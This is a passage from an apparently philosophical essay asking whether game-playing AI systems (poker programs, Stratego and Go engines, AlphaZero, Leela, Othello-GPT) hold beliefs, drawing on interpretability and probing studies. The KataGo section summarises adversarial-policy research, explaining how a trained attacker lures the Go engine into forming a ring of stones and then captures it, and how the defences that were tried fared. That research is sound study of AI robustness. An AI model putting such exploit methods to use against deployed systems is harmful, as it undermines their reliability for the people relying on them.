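Haugeland was prepared to say that animals lack the commitment he meant, and babies presumably lack it too. That is a serious drawback in a theory of belief, because a dog that runs to the door when it hears a car, finds a stranger there and goes back to its basket has apparently corrected itself. Adults often fall short of it as well. The candidate masters who settled for the smothered mate were not trying very hard to get the position right, but they would have accepted the correction if someone had shown them the shorter mate, and might have been annoyed with themselves.

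Engineers could build part of what Deep Blue lacked. A robot with a camera could compare the board with its record after every move. If the two differed, it could stop the clock, review the game to find the error and, if that failed, call the arbiter, even when the error was in its favour. Smith would still ask whether the robot cared about the position or was merely following a checking procedure that its designers cared about. If no amount of such behaviour could answer that question, his requirement would start to resemble the demand for consciousness that Hauser found in Searle.

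## A poker program that calculates what its opponent may hold

A chess program can hardly be wrong about where the pieces are, because both players see the whole board and the program's record will match it as long as someone enters the moves correctly. A poker player can easily be wrong about the current position, because the opponent's cards are face down. In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages, and the players bet along the way. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) quotes John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, who thought real life was like this, consisting of bluffing and trying to work out how the other player will read one's intentions.

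A chess variant called Fog of War also has hidden information. Each player sees only the squares that her own pieces could move to. If one of her pawns can't advance, she knows that something is standing in front of it, but often not what.

### From a bet to a probability

Engineers call a probability distribution over the situations a system may be in a "belief state". Suppose a poker program sorts its opponent's possible hands into strong and weak, and gives a strong hand a probability of 0.2. It assumes that the opponent bets with 90 per cent of strong hands and 30 per cent of weak ones. The opponent bets. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a strong hand is now

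(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43.

In a hundred such deals, the opponent would bet 18 of 20 strong hands and 24 of 80 weak hands. So 18 of the 42 bets would come from strong hands. If the opponent had not bet, the probability of a strong hand would have fallen to about 0.03.

The program can use this number to decide what to do. Suppose the pot held £20 before the opponent bet £10, and the program's hand beats the weak hands but loses to the strong ones. If we ignore later betting, matching the bet gains 0.57 × £30 − 0.43 × £10, or about £13 on average, so the program matches it. The opponent then bets another £40. If the same betting habits apply, the probability of a strong hand rises to 0.69. Matching this bet would lose about £3 on average, so the program folds, giving up the hand.

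Actual programs distinguish far more than two kinds of hand. A deck contains 1,326 possible pairs of cards, and 1,225 remain after excluding the program's own two. But these programs work on the same principle and have the same weakness, because they can't observe how an opponent bets with each hand. The first bet should have raised the probability of a strong hand to 1 if the opponent never bets with a weak one, but left it at 0.2 if he bets with everything.

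### Whose belief?

ReBeL, a poker program from Facebook, assumes that everyone knows every player's strategy. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain the idea with an imaginary game. Two players get one card each, but only a referee may look at the cards. On her turn, a player announces how likely she would be to fold, match or raise with each of the 52 cards she might have. The referee checks her card and picks an action for her with those probabilities. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each player is to hold each card, and they all get the same 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. Brown and colleagues call this a public belief state. ReBeL learned how much such states are worth by playing against itself, and it searches through them much as a chess program searches through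 positions. It beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, over 7,500 hands.

In an ordinary game, however, these 104 numbers are what a spectator would believe if she knew both players' strategies but had seen neither card. Neither player holds these beliefs, because each has looked at her own card.

DeepStack, which also beat professional players, stores something even less like a belief of its own. Between moves it keeps a probability for each hand it might have, given how it has played, although it can see which hand it has. It needs these probabilities because its opponent can't see its cards and has to judge them by its bets. For each hand the opponent might have, it stores how much he could expect to win with that hand, but not how likely he is to have it. It changes none of these numbers when he bets. It tries out probabilities for both players' hands only when it has to act, looking for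 a way of playing that limits the opponent's expected winnings to the stored amounts.

Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, use a simple guessing game to show why programs take such precautions. An opponent hides a coin with heads or tails showing. The program wins one point for correctly guessing heads, two for correctly guessing tails, and nothing for a wrong guess. The opponent's best strategy is to show heads two times in three. If the program believes he is doing this, it will calculate that guessing heads averages 2/3 of a point and guessing tails averages 1/3 × 2, which is also 2/3, so it may as well guess tails every time. But an opponent who notices can show heads every time, and the program will win nothing. To be safe, the program must guess heads two times in three, but its belief about the opponent gives it no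 reason to choose that mix over any other.

ReBeL works out its strategies in many rounds of improvement. During a game it picks one of these rounds at random and assumes that everyone is playing that round's strategies. Brown and colleagues prove that, averaged over these random choices, an opponent can gain very little by knowing how the program works. If Williams was right that we can't believe something just by deciding to, a person who drew lots to choose what to assume about her opponent would be acting on a supposition rather than a belief, and the same seems to be true of ReBeL.

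### Guessing at hidden pieces

In Stratego, a board war game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent learns for certain what a piece is only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, far too many for the methods that worked in poker. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe Ataraxos, a program with a separate "belief network" that predicts what the hidden pieces are. They trained this network on games the program had played against itself, where the identity of every piece was recorded. Before each move, the network generates plausible boards, and the program tests candidate moves on them, looking up to 40 moves ahead. Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15 games, lost one and drew four.

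The belief network guesses what the hidden pieces would be if the opponent played as Ataraxos does, but people play differently. Players noticed, for example, that Ataraxos puts valuable pieces near the front more often than people do, so it presumably overestimated how often Niemeijer's would be there. To see how much the guesses mattered, Sokota and colleagues replaced them with guesses that would suit an opponent who moved at random. The program's rating fell from 2218 to 2148. The margins of error for the two ratings overlap, and a version that didn't look ahead at all scored 2095, so quite poor guesses seem to do the program little harm. Its rating dropped much further, to 1733, when the researchers removed a restraint that keeps its choices close to the habits it learned in training, because it then relied too heavily on other players behaving as it does.

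The program can play well even without a belief network. The network wasn't ready when matches began in a smaller version of Stratego, with eight pieces a side, so Ataraxos chose its moves without looking ahead. It still won series against three of the four top-ranked players. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, also used plain self-play to train a network that beat the two strongest human players of an online strategy game with hidden information. An interpretationist can ascribe beliefs about hidden pieces to such a network if that helps predict its moves. A representationalist would want to know whether anything in its activations stands for those pieces.

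Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, tracks which positions are possible but takes much less account of how likely each one is. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, explain that it stores every position compatible with what it has seen, usually up to a million. Before each move it picks at most a few hundred of these at random, without favouring those that a sensible opponent would be more likely to reach. It beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to four. Obscuro also takes some account of what its opponent knows. It ignores a position if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled that position out. This is a little like the beliefs about beliefs that Davidson required. But he also required a believer to be able to recognise that her own belief was false, and Obscuro cannot represent its own list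 as mistaken.

### Probabilities and beliefs

A poker program that stores the 0.43 does well on several of the six tests. The number is explicit, so an engineer can print it. The program updates it with evidence, by a rule that people follow only roughly, and takes it into account when deciding whether to call or fold.

It is less clear that the number can be false. If the opponent's hand is weak, Anna would be wrong to believe that it was strong, but a program that gave a strong hand a probability of 0.43 would not be wrong in that way, only less accurate than if it had given 0.2. We could say that the program believes the hand is strong once the probability passes 0.9, but the program doesn't use such a threshold, because it bases its decision directly on the probabilities. Someone who thinks believing means taking something to be true could therefore say that the program has degrees of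 confidence but no beliefs about the hand.

This doesn't seem a strong reason to deny it beliefs altogether. People often act on things they are only fairly sure of. The program also acts on some assumptions without reservation. In the example, it took for granted that the opponent bets 30 per cent of his weak hands, which may be false.

People don't calculate 1,225 probabilities when they play poker. A woman playing her brother may just think that he has a good hand, or that he is bluffing because he lost the last three hands. The language models that Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) tested in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* didn't seem to consider the full range of possible hands either. Even the best model misread its own cards in about 2 per cent of hands, typically by mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit. All of the models lost to GTO Wizard AI, a specialised poker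 program that plays better than people do.

However, the program's 0.43 affects only its play, while the woman can also act on her opinion in other ways. If she thinks her brother is bluffing because he needs money, she may let him win, or ask him afterwards whether he is all right.

### A marked deck

Suppose Ben plays poker every Friday against someone whose cards have tiny marks on their backs. When Ben bets with a strong hand, his opponent nearly always folds. At first Ben doesn't suspect anything, and he might put the chance that the deck is marked at one in a thousand. Suppose also that an honest opponent would fold to these bets half the time, and a cheat 95 per cent of the time. After ten folds in a row, the probability that the deck is marked should be about 0.38, and after fifteen it should be about 0.94. Ben won't calculate this, but at some point he will probably start to look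 at the backs of the cards.

A typical poker program can't detect a marked deck, because its distribution covers only the hands its opponent might have. In effect, it gives a marked deck a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a number that reflects the new evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. After fifteen folds, or fifteen thousand, the program will still treat each fold only as evidence about the opponent's cards. GTO Wizard AI would not even connect the fifteen hands, since Provost and colleagues report that it doesn't adjust to particular opponents. It plays so that nobody can beat it by much on average, but that protection holds only if the opponent can't see its cards.

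Nobody has to list every possibility. Gabriele Farina, who worked on Ataraxos, says in Zewe (2026), *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, that real tasks often involve too many possibilities to go through. Ataraxos generates possible boards as it needs them, but only boards allowed by the rules its designers supplied. If a piece had fallen under the table, none of the boards it generated would show this.

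An engineer could add "the deck is marked" to a poker program's list of possibilities, with a small probability. The program could then detect marked cards, but not a mirror placed behind its own cards. The engineer could try adding "something else is going on" to cover everything left over. But to update that possibility, the program would need a probability for fifteen folds if something else is going on, which depends on what that something is. People face the same difficulty if we describe them as following Bayes' rule. Ben seems able to think of a new explanation when the old ones begin to look strained, and only then ask how likely it is.

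He may be wrong. A player on a losing streak can suspect everyone at the table without reason, which a program with a fixed list never does. People also don't need to have thought of every possibility to have beliefs. An eight-year-old girl who has never heard of marked cards can correctly believe that her grandfather has an ace.

So the fixed list by itself doesn't show that the program has no beliefs about its opponent's hand, but it makes any such beliefs harder to correct than the girl's. If someone tells her about marked cards, she can review the games she has lost, look at the deck, and ask for a new one. The poker program has no way to represent that information, and it can only fold, match the bet or raise.

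## AlphaZero, Leela and KataGo: programs that learned to judge positions

The program that brought its queen out early contained its programmer's opinions about chess, such as how many pawns a queen is worth. AlphaZero, from the AI laboratory DeepMind, started with only the rules. It learned to judge positions by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human player. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) learned chess in the same way, and KataGo learned the board game Go. If these programs have beliefs about their games, no programmer wrote those beliefs into them.

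### From a position to a move

AlphaZero's neural network receives the current position and the seven before it as a stack of eight-by-eight grids, much like the twelve numbers in a conventional program. The network passes these grids through twenty blocks of layers, then outputs a probability for each possible next move and the expected result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

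The program could just play the most probable move, but it plays much better when it also searches. It runs hundreds of simulations, each of which follows one line of play until it reaches a position the program hasn't examined. The network estimates the result from there, and the program adds the estimate to the averages for the moves that led to it. At each step of a simulation, the program tries the move with the highest value of, roughly,

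*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

*Q* is the average result of the move so far, *P* is the probability the network gave it, *n* is how many simulations have tried it, *N* is how many have tried any move from that position, and *c* is a constant. The second part is large for moves that have a high probability but few trials. Suppose *c* is 1 and the program has run 16 simulations:

| Move | *P* | *n* | *Q* | Total |
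|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen retreats | 0.6 | 10 | +0.10 | 0.32 |
| Knight blocks the bishop | 0.3 | 5 | +0.20 | 0.40 |
| Rook captures a defended pawn | 0.1 | 1 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

The next simulation tries the knight move, although the network originally gave the queen move twice the probability. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

At first the network's weights are random, so the program plays senseless games against itself. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the network's probability for each move closer to the share of simulations that move received, and its expected result closer to the actual result of the game. Because a search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone, the network learns from a slightly stronger player than itself, and the searches improve as the network does.

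### Human ideas in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to find out whether the network had learned human ideas about chess. They took some from the hand-written evaluation function of an old version of Stockfish and added 116 of their own, such as whether a piece is pinned. For each idea, they trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They did this for every block of the network and many stages of its training.

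Many of the probes worked well. From 64,000 training steps onwards, a probe halfway through the network accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Before 16,000 steps, it accounted for very little. Another probe detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and was more accurate in later blocks. The network therefore seems to compute something about what its opponent could do next.

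McGrath and colleagues also checked which ideas best predicted the network's expected result. The number and value of the pieces began to help predict it at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the values of the pieces were close to those beginners learn.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, reached similar conclusions. Before seeing the other results, he looked at samples of games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version from 16,000 training steps lost because it misjudged the value of pieces, while the main difference between the versions from 32,000 and 64,000 steps was their grasp of king safety. The evidence an interpretationist would rely on, like Kramnik's, therefore agrees in this case with the evidence a representationalist would rely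 on, like that from the probes.

However, a probe can't distinguish an idea from something else that usually accompanies it. A probe for king safety might be detecting that the enemy queen is nearby. Interventions could help, but McGrath and colleagues point out that it is hard to change one chess idea at a time. For example, if a queen under attack is shielding its own king from check, we can't move the queen to safety to see what difference that makes without also exposing the king. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem, but may produce a combination that never occurs in real play and makes all the network's later calculations meaningless.

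In 12 positions, a probe predicted a score much too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's score leaves out a capture that is about to happen, because its search will account for it. AlphaZero's network seems to have already taken the capture into account.

People had these ideas before AlphaZero. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) developed a way to extract ideas from AlphaZero that were new to human players, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four leading grandmasters studied the ideas and got better at solving such positions. The study was small, but it suggests that what AlphaZero had learned was general enough for people to pick up and use. It doesn't follow that AlphaZero believed what the grandmasters came to believe, because people can also learn from things that have no beliefs, as a forester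 learns about past droughts from tree rings.

### Looking ahead without a search

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela's network with the search switched off. Even then the network plays very strongly, with a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. In one of the paper's puzzles, White can win only by moving a knight to g6, where a pawn captures it. White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The network chooses the knight move, and Jenner and colleagues wanted to know whether anything inside the network represented the rook's later move.

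The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network could solve and a weaker network couldn't. Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board, so they could test the squares one at a time. They altered each puzzle slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the network no longer favoured the puzzle's winning move. Then they ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered position.

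The square White would move to on its second move, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Replacing its activations in one of the later layers had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the right move from 50 per cent to 13. The most influential other square, leaving aside the altered square and the one White was about to move to, had an average effect that would cut it only to about 37 per cent.

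They also found how some of this information travelled. The network's attention heads pass information between squares, and each head has 4,096 numbers, one for every pairing of squares, that control how much is passed. In one head, a single number often controlled the flow from the later square back to the earlier one (from h4 to g6). Setting this number to zero did far more damage than zeroing the other 4,095. A probe of the network correctly predicted where White's next piece would land 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe of a network with random weights.

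This is better evidence of representation than the probes of AlphaZero provided, because the network uses what the probe reads. But the network is representing a possible future, as Anna did when she pictured her queen three moves ahead. If the network believes anything here, it believes that moving the knight will work, and the state representing the rook on h4 helps produce that belief. We also learn little from the experiment about how such states go wrong, because the researchers kept only puzzles that the network solved.

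Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh move counting both sides, although the traces of the last moves were faint. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves. Disrupting the square that mattered later in one line often made the network favour the other line, which suggests that it weighs alternatives. But the effects depended heavily on the pattern of squares involved and on whether the line ended in checkmate. Cruz concludes that this could be either real planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

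The network can also find the right move and then play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different one. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were still present. Sandmann and colleagues then altered the activations near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a more ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 that the original had missed but missed 129 that the original had solved, so giving more weight to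 those threats sometimes helped.

It is hard to say whether the network believes that the sacrifice wins. When the researchers gave it the positions after the sacrifice and after the move it preferred, it predicted a better result after the sacrifice in 97 per cent of cases. Like the person who can't think of a word ending in "mt", the network has information that it can use for one purpose, judging positions, but not for another, choosing a move. It differs from the candidate masters who settled for a familiar checkmate, because they never found the shorter one, while Leela's network finds the answer and then loses it. With enough search, the whole program usually finds the sacrifice, because the search has the network evaluate the position that follows it.

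### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it, which removes the whole group from the board. Much of the skill lies in judging which groups are safe long before any capture happens.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker plays badly, and amateurs beat it. But it gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's own, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to rescue the ring before the attacker captures it, a mistake that a person would avoid.

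The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo ran ten million, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 per cent of the time. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally let a professional beat anyone.

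For most of each game it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent. The estimate then fell sharply, often only one move before the attacker captured the ring. The attacker's estimate changed more gradually and was less confident.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings as the starting point for a small share of its training games. This worked against the original attacker. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a KataGo network from May 2023 beat it in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games without using search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new network, the attacker won 47 per cent of games when the network searched with 4,096 simulations.

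Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and two further defences. In one, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. In the other, they built a new Go program with a different kind of network. New or retrained attackers could still win by capturing rings:

| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
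|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| New kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of its own research. The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version at 512 simulations but only 4 per cent at 4,096. But Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that did not involve rings. An attacker won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations by getting the network to give away two stones for no reason.

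KataGo's network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer suggested that it had learned a local rule for telling whether a group is safe, and that this rule broke down on large rings. The new kind of network tested this explanation because it can connect distant points directly. It had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself seldom has a blind spot exploited, because its opponent shares it.

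### A false belief, or none

A girl who leaves her bicycle unlocked outside a shop may believe that nobody will steal it, or she may never have thought about theft. If the bicycle is stolen, she had a false belief about theft only in the first case.

KataGo's expectation of winning was clearly wrong, because it put its chances at 99 per cent in game after game that it lost. A single defeat wouldn't have refuted that estimate. It is harder to say whether KataGo also falsely believed that the ring was safe.

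Ascribing beliefs to KataGo is useful. It defends other groups when they are in danger, so it makes sense to say it has opinions about which groups are safe. If we say it thinks the ring is safe, we can predict that it will play elsewhere while its opponent closes in. Someone can beat it by relying on that prediction, which may be all Dennett would require for a belief.

Tseng and colleagues say instead that the best Go programs "fail to represent" ring shapes, which amateurs easily learn to recognise. On this reading, nothing in KataGo stands for the ring as a single group whose safety is in question, so KataGo is more like the girl who never thought about theft. Or perhaps some state in the network stands only for something local, such as that each stretch of the ring has enough room around it. That could be true even though the ring cannot be saved, in which case KataGo would have made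 a bad judgement without representing anything falsely.

KataGo predicts which player will own each point on the board at the end of the game, but this output may not settle the matter. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses the predictions to measure the tension in a position. If they assigned the points under KataGo's ring to KataGo until just before the capture, that would look like an explicit prediction that the ring would survive. But Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo doesn't use this output to choose its moves. It exists only to speed up training, so the predictions could be a by-product, like some of the counts in Huang and Chang's image network.

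An intervention would be more convincing. Researchers could train a probe to tell safe groups from unsafe ones in ordinary positions, then apply it when KataGo has a ring in danger. If the probe classified the ring as safe, they could push the activations towards "unsafe". If KataGo then defended the ring, lowered its estimate of its chance of winning and stopped relying on the ring to attack neighbouring stones, that would be good evidence that it had falsely believed the ring was safe. If the probe gave no consistent result for rings, or if changing the activations made no difference, it would be more plausible that KataGo had no belief about whether the ring was safe. To test whether the internal state the probe detects represents only something local, researchers would also need groups that look healthy in every part but are doomed for reasons unrelated to rings.

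Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations for a position containing a ring with those for a position in which a single changed stone broke the ring. A few parts of one layer responded very differently to the two positions, and later training against the attack changed the same parts. These parts are a possible starting point for further study, but Wang and colleagues didn't try changing their activations to see what KataGo would do.

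The history of the defences is some evidence that KataGo didn't simply hold a false belief that rings are safe. A person who held that belief, and then learned that opponents can capture rings, would look out for rings of any length, whatever was inside them. KataGo learned to stop one attack and then lost to another that people can barely tell apart from it. If training had corrected a single belief about rings, the correction should have carried over to the second attack. Training seems instead to have changed KataGo's responses to particular shapes.

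A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo almost had the right concept, with one or two bugs, or had so many misjudgements that they could never all be fixed. The later defeats look more like a case of many misjudgements. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports that another Go network misjudged a different rare pattern, in which a player lets the opponent capture some stones to capture others in return. I think KataGo may well have beliefs about the safety of ordinary groups, but its record with rings doesn't justify saying that it believes rings are safe.

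On Davidson's view, it would have no beliefs about either, because it can no more recognise its own mistakes than Deep Blue could.

### Dretske's learning condition

Dretske thought that whether a state means anything to a creature depends partly on how it came to control the creature's behaviour. Suppose a rat gets food by pressing a bar, but only while a light is on. Some state of its brain occurs whenever the light is on. At first this state doesn't affect whether the rat presses the bar. As the rat learns, the state starts to make it press the bar because the state indicates that the light is on. Dretske says that the state then acquires the function of indicating that the light is on. Like the bacterium's magnets, it can now misrepresent, for instance if a reflection triggers it while the light is off.

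The rat presses the bar now because the light has just come on and produced a certain brain state. That state came to cause pressing because of what it indicated while the rat was learning. In a thermostat, the bend in the metal strip has its effect because an engineer took account of what the bend indicates and wired the device accordingly.

A conventional chess program, like the thermostat, depends on its designer's beliefs: it subtracts 0.6 for Anna's exposed king because a programmer believed that exposed kings are dangerous. Nobody set such a penalty in AlphaZero. If a pattern of activations tends to occur when a king is exposed, and players with exposed kings keep losing, training adjusts the network so that the pattern lowers the expected result. The pattern comes to have this effect because of what it indicated in AlphaZero's own games, so self-play seems to meet Dretske's condition,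 which hand-written rules don't meet.

The network differs from the rat, whose brain already had a state that indicated the light before learning made that state affect its behavior. In a network with random weights, hardly anything indicates whether a king is safe in a form that the network could use. The indicator and its effect on the expected result develop together, over tens of thousands of training steps. I don't think this weakens the argument, since the effect still depends on what the state indicates.

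The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied is a less clear case, because it learned from games that an earlier network had played with the help of search, not from its own wins and losses. But people can also learn chess from other players' games. A boy who studies Kasparov's games and comes to see that exposed kings are dangerous has acquired a belief, even if he has never lost a game that way.

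A bigger problem is what the states mean. On Dretske's definition, nothing can falsely indicate something, so during learning the state has to occur together with whatever it will later represent. If KataGo hardly ever encountered a ring in danger during self-play, "this group is safe" and "each part of this group has room around it" would almost always have been true of the same groups. Nothing in its learning would then make the state represent one rather than the other, so we couldn't say that the state was false when a ring appeared. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, makes a general objection of this kind, arguing that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't show how misrepresentation is possible.

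Training against the attackers may have changed this. KataGo played many games in which each part of a ring had room but the ring was lost, and a state that tracked only the local fact would have led to defeats. The later versions are therefore more likely than the original to have a state whose job is to indicate that the whole group is safe. If so, there is also more reason to say they are mistaken when a new attacker captures a ring.

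Philosophers have also objected to making meaning depend on history. They imagine Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of a person that comes into existence by chance. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* explains that the example targets theories like Dretske's, among others, because Swampman has no history to give his states content. He would say he believed it was raining and put up an umbrella, but on such theories his words and thoughts would mean nothing. Similarly, if someone typed in millions of random weights and happened to produce AlphaZero, the program would choose the same moves using the same computations, yet on Dretske's view it would represent nothing about chess. An ordinary copy of AlphaZero is less of a problem for this view, because its weights result from the original's training.

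Self-play may give a network's states meaning, but the network doesn't keep learning after training ends. If food stopped following the light, the rat would gradually stop pressing the bar. A finished KataGo network's weights stay fixed while it plays, so it could lose a thousand games to the same trick and still estimate the same high chance of winning in the next one, until someone trained it again.

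## Othello-GPT and chess language models: a board recovered from lists of moves

AlphaZero, Leela and KataGo receive every position as a grid, so their networks never have to work out where the pieces are. A language model, a network trained to predict how a text continues, may get only a list of moves. It could learn which moves tend to follow which, as someone might learn to finish familiar phrases in a language she doesn't understand. Or it could work out the position from the moves and base its predictions on that. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which happens. They chose the board game Othello because it has simple rules but far too many games to memorise.

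### Predicting the next move

In Othello, two players put black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. The game begins with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Suppose Black opens at C5. The white disc on D5 lies between two black ones, so it turns black. White can reply at C6, which traps the same disc on the diagonal between C6 and E4 and turns it white again. The list of moves, "C5 C6", doesn't record either of D5's colour changes.

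Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million such lists. It has eight layers and treats each game as a sentence in a language of 60 words, one for each square where a player can put a disc. The training data didn't include the rules or the fact that C5 is next to C6. The games consisted of random legal moves, so the network could learn which moves were legal but not which were good.

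On new games, the move Othello-GPT rated most probable was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened at C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an analogy to explain what the researchers did next. You are playing Othello, and a bird that can't see the board starts calling out legal moves. Then you find two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid, showing the exact state of your game. You would naturally conclude that the bird was using the seeds to keep track of the game. You could test this by swapping a seed for one of the other sort and listening to what the bird called next.

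Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board inside the model with probes, which they trained to tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes that used only a weighted sum of the activations were wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer. Slightly more complex probes, with a hidden layer of their own, were wrong about only 1.7 per cent at the model's seventh layer.

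However, a more complex probe can compute more of its answer itself. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how such a probe might mislead us: it could recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and work out a board that the network had never represented. But the activations of a network with random weights also carry some information about the moves, and the same kind of probe misclassified 26 per cent of squares on such a network.

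To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe gave a different colour for one chosen square. Then they compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every move it wrongly included or left out. Over 1,000 positions it made 0.12 mistakes on average, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered board, so the network can't have memorised what to do there, and the average was 0.06.

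The researchers had to repeat the change at each layer from the one where they started to the last. In one example, they changed a disc's colour at one layer and the next layer changed it back. The activations for the earlier moves were still intact, so the network could recompute the original colour from them.

### Mine, yours and empty

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the simpler probes had failed. The network stores whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, and doesn't store the colours in a form that a weighted sum can read. A black disc on D5 counts as "mine" when Black is about to move and as "yours" when White is. Weighted-sum probes trained to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. This makes the clever-probe explanation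 much less plausible, because a weighted sum can't work out which discs have changed colour during a game.

Storing the board this way makes sense because the rules are the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers may miss what a network represents if they look only for the categories people would use.

Their discovery also made it much easier to change the board. At each layer the network has 512 activations for the latest move, which we can write as a list *h*. The probe supplies another list of 512 numbers, *p*, for "E6 is mine". To turn an opponent's disc on E6 into one of the current player's, the researchers add a multiple of *p* at each layer:

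*h*′ = *h* + *α* × *p*(E6, mine).

The number *α* sets the size of the change. If the network had only three activations, (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), and *p* were (0, 1, 0.5), an *α* of 2 would produce (0.2, 1.0, 1.5). Adding the list for "E6 is empty" removes the disc instead. After such changes, the network made an average of 0.10 mistakes when a disc had switched sides and 0.02 when one had been removed. If its predictions had stayed the same, it would have averaged about 2.7 mistakes in both cases.

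Other language models can learn the board too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven of them, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral, on Othello and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board.

### The strength of a chess player

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks on 16 million chess games that people had played on Lichess. The networks received the games one character at a time, so they had to learn that "Nf3" was a single move. The larger network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and won 64 per cent of its games against Stockfish at its weakest setting. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one had departed from all those in the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't repeating games from its training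 data.

Karvonen's best probe correctly identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares. To test whether the network used this information, he found a piece it was about to move and removed that piece from the network's activations, without changing the input text. If this had no effect, only about 41 per cent of the network's moves would have been legal on a board without the piece, mostly because it would often have moved the missing piece. After the change, 92 per cent were legal. But the method was imprecise. In one example, deleting a pawn on c2 also made the network's record of the other pawns less distinct.

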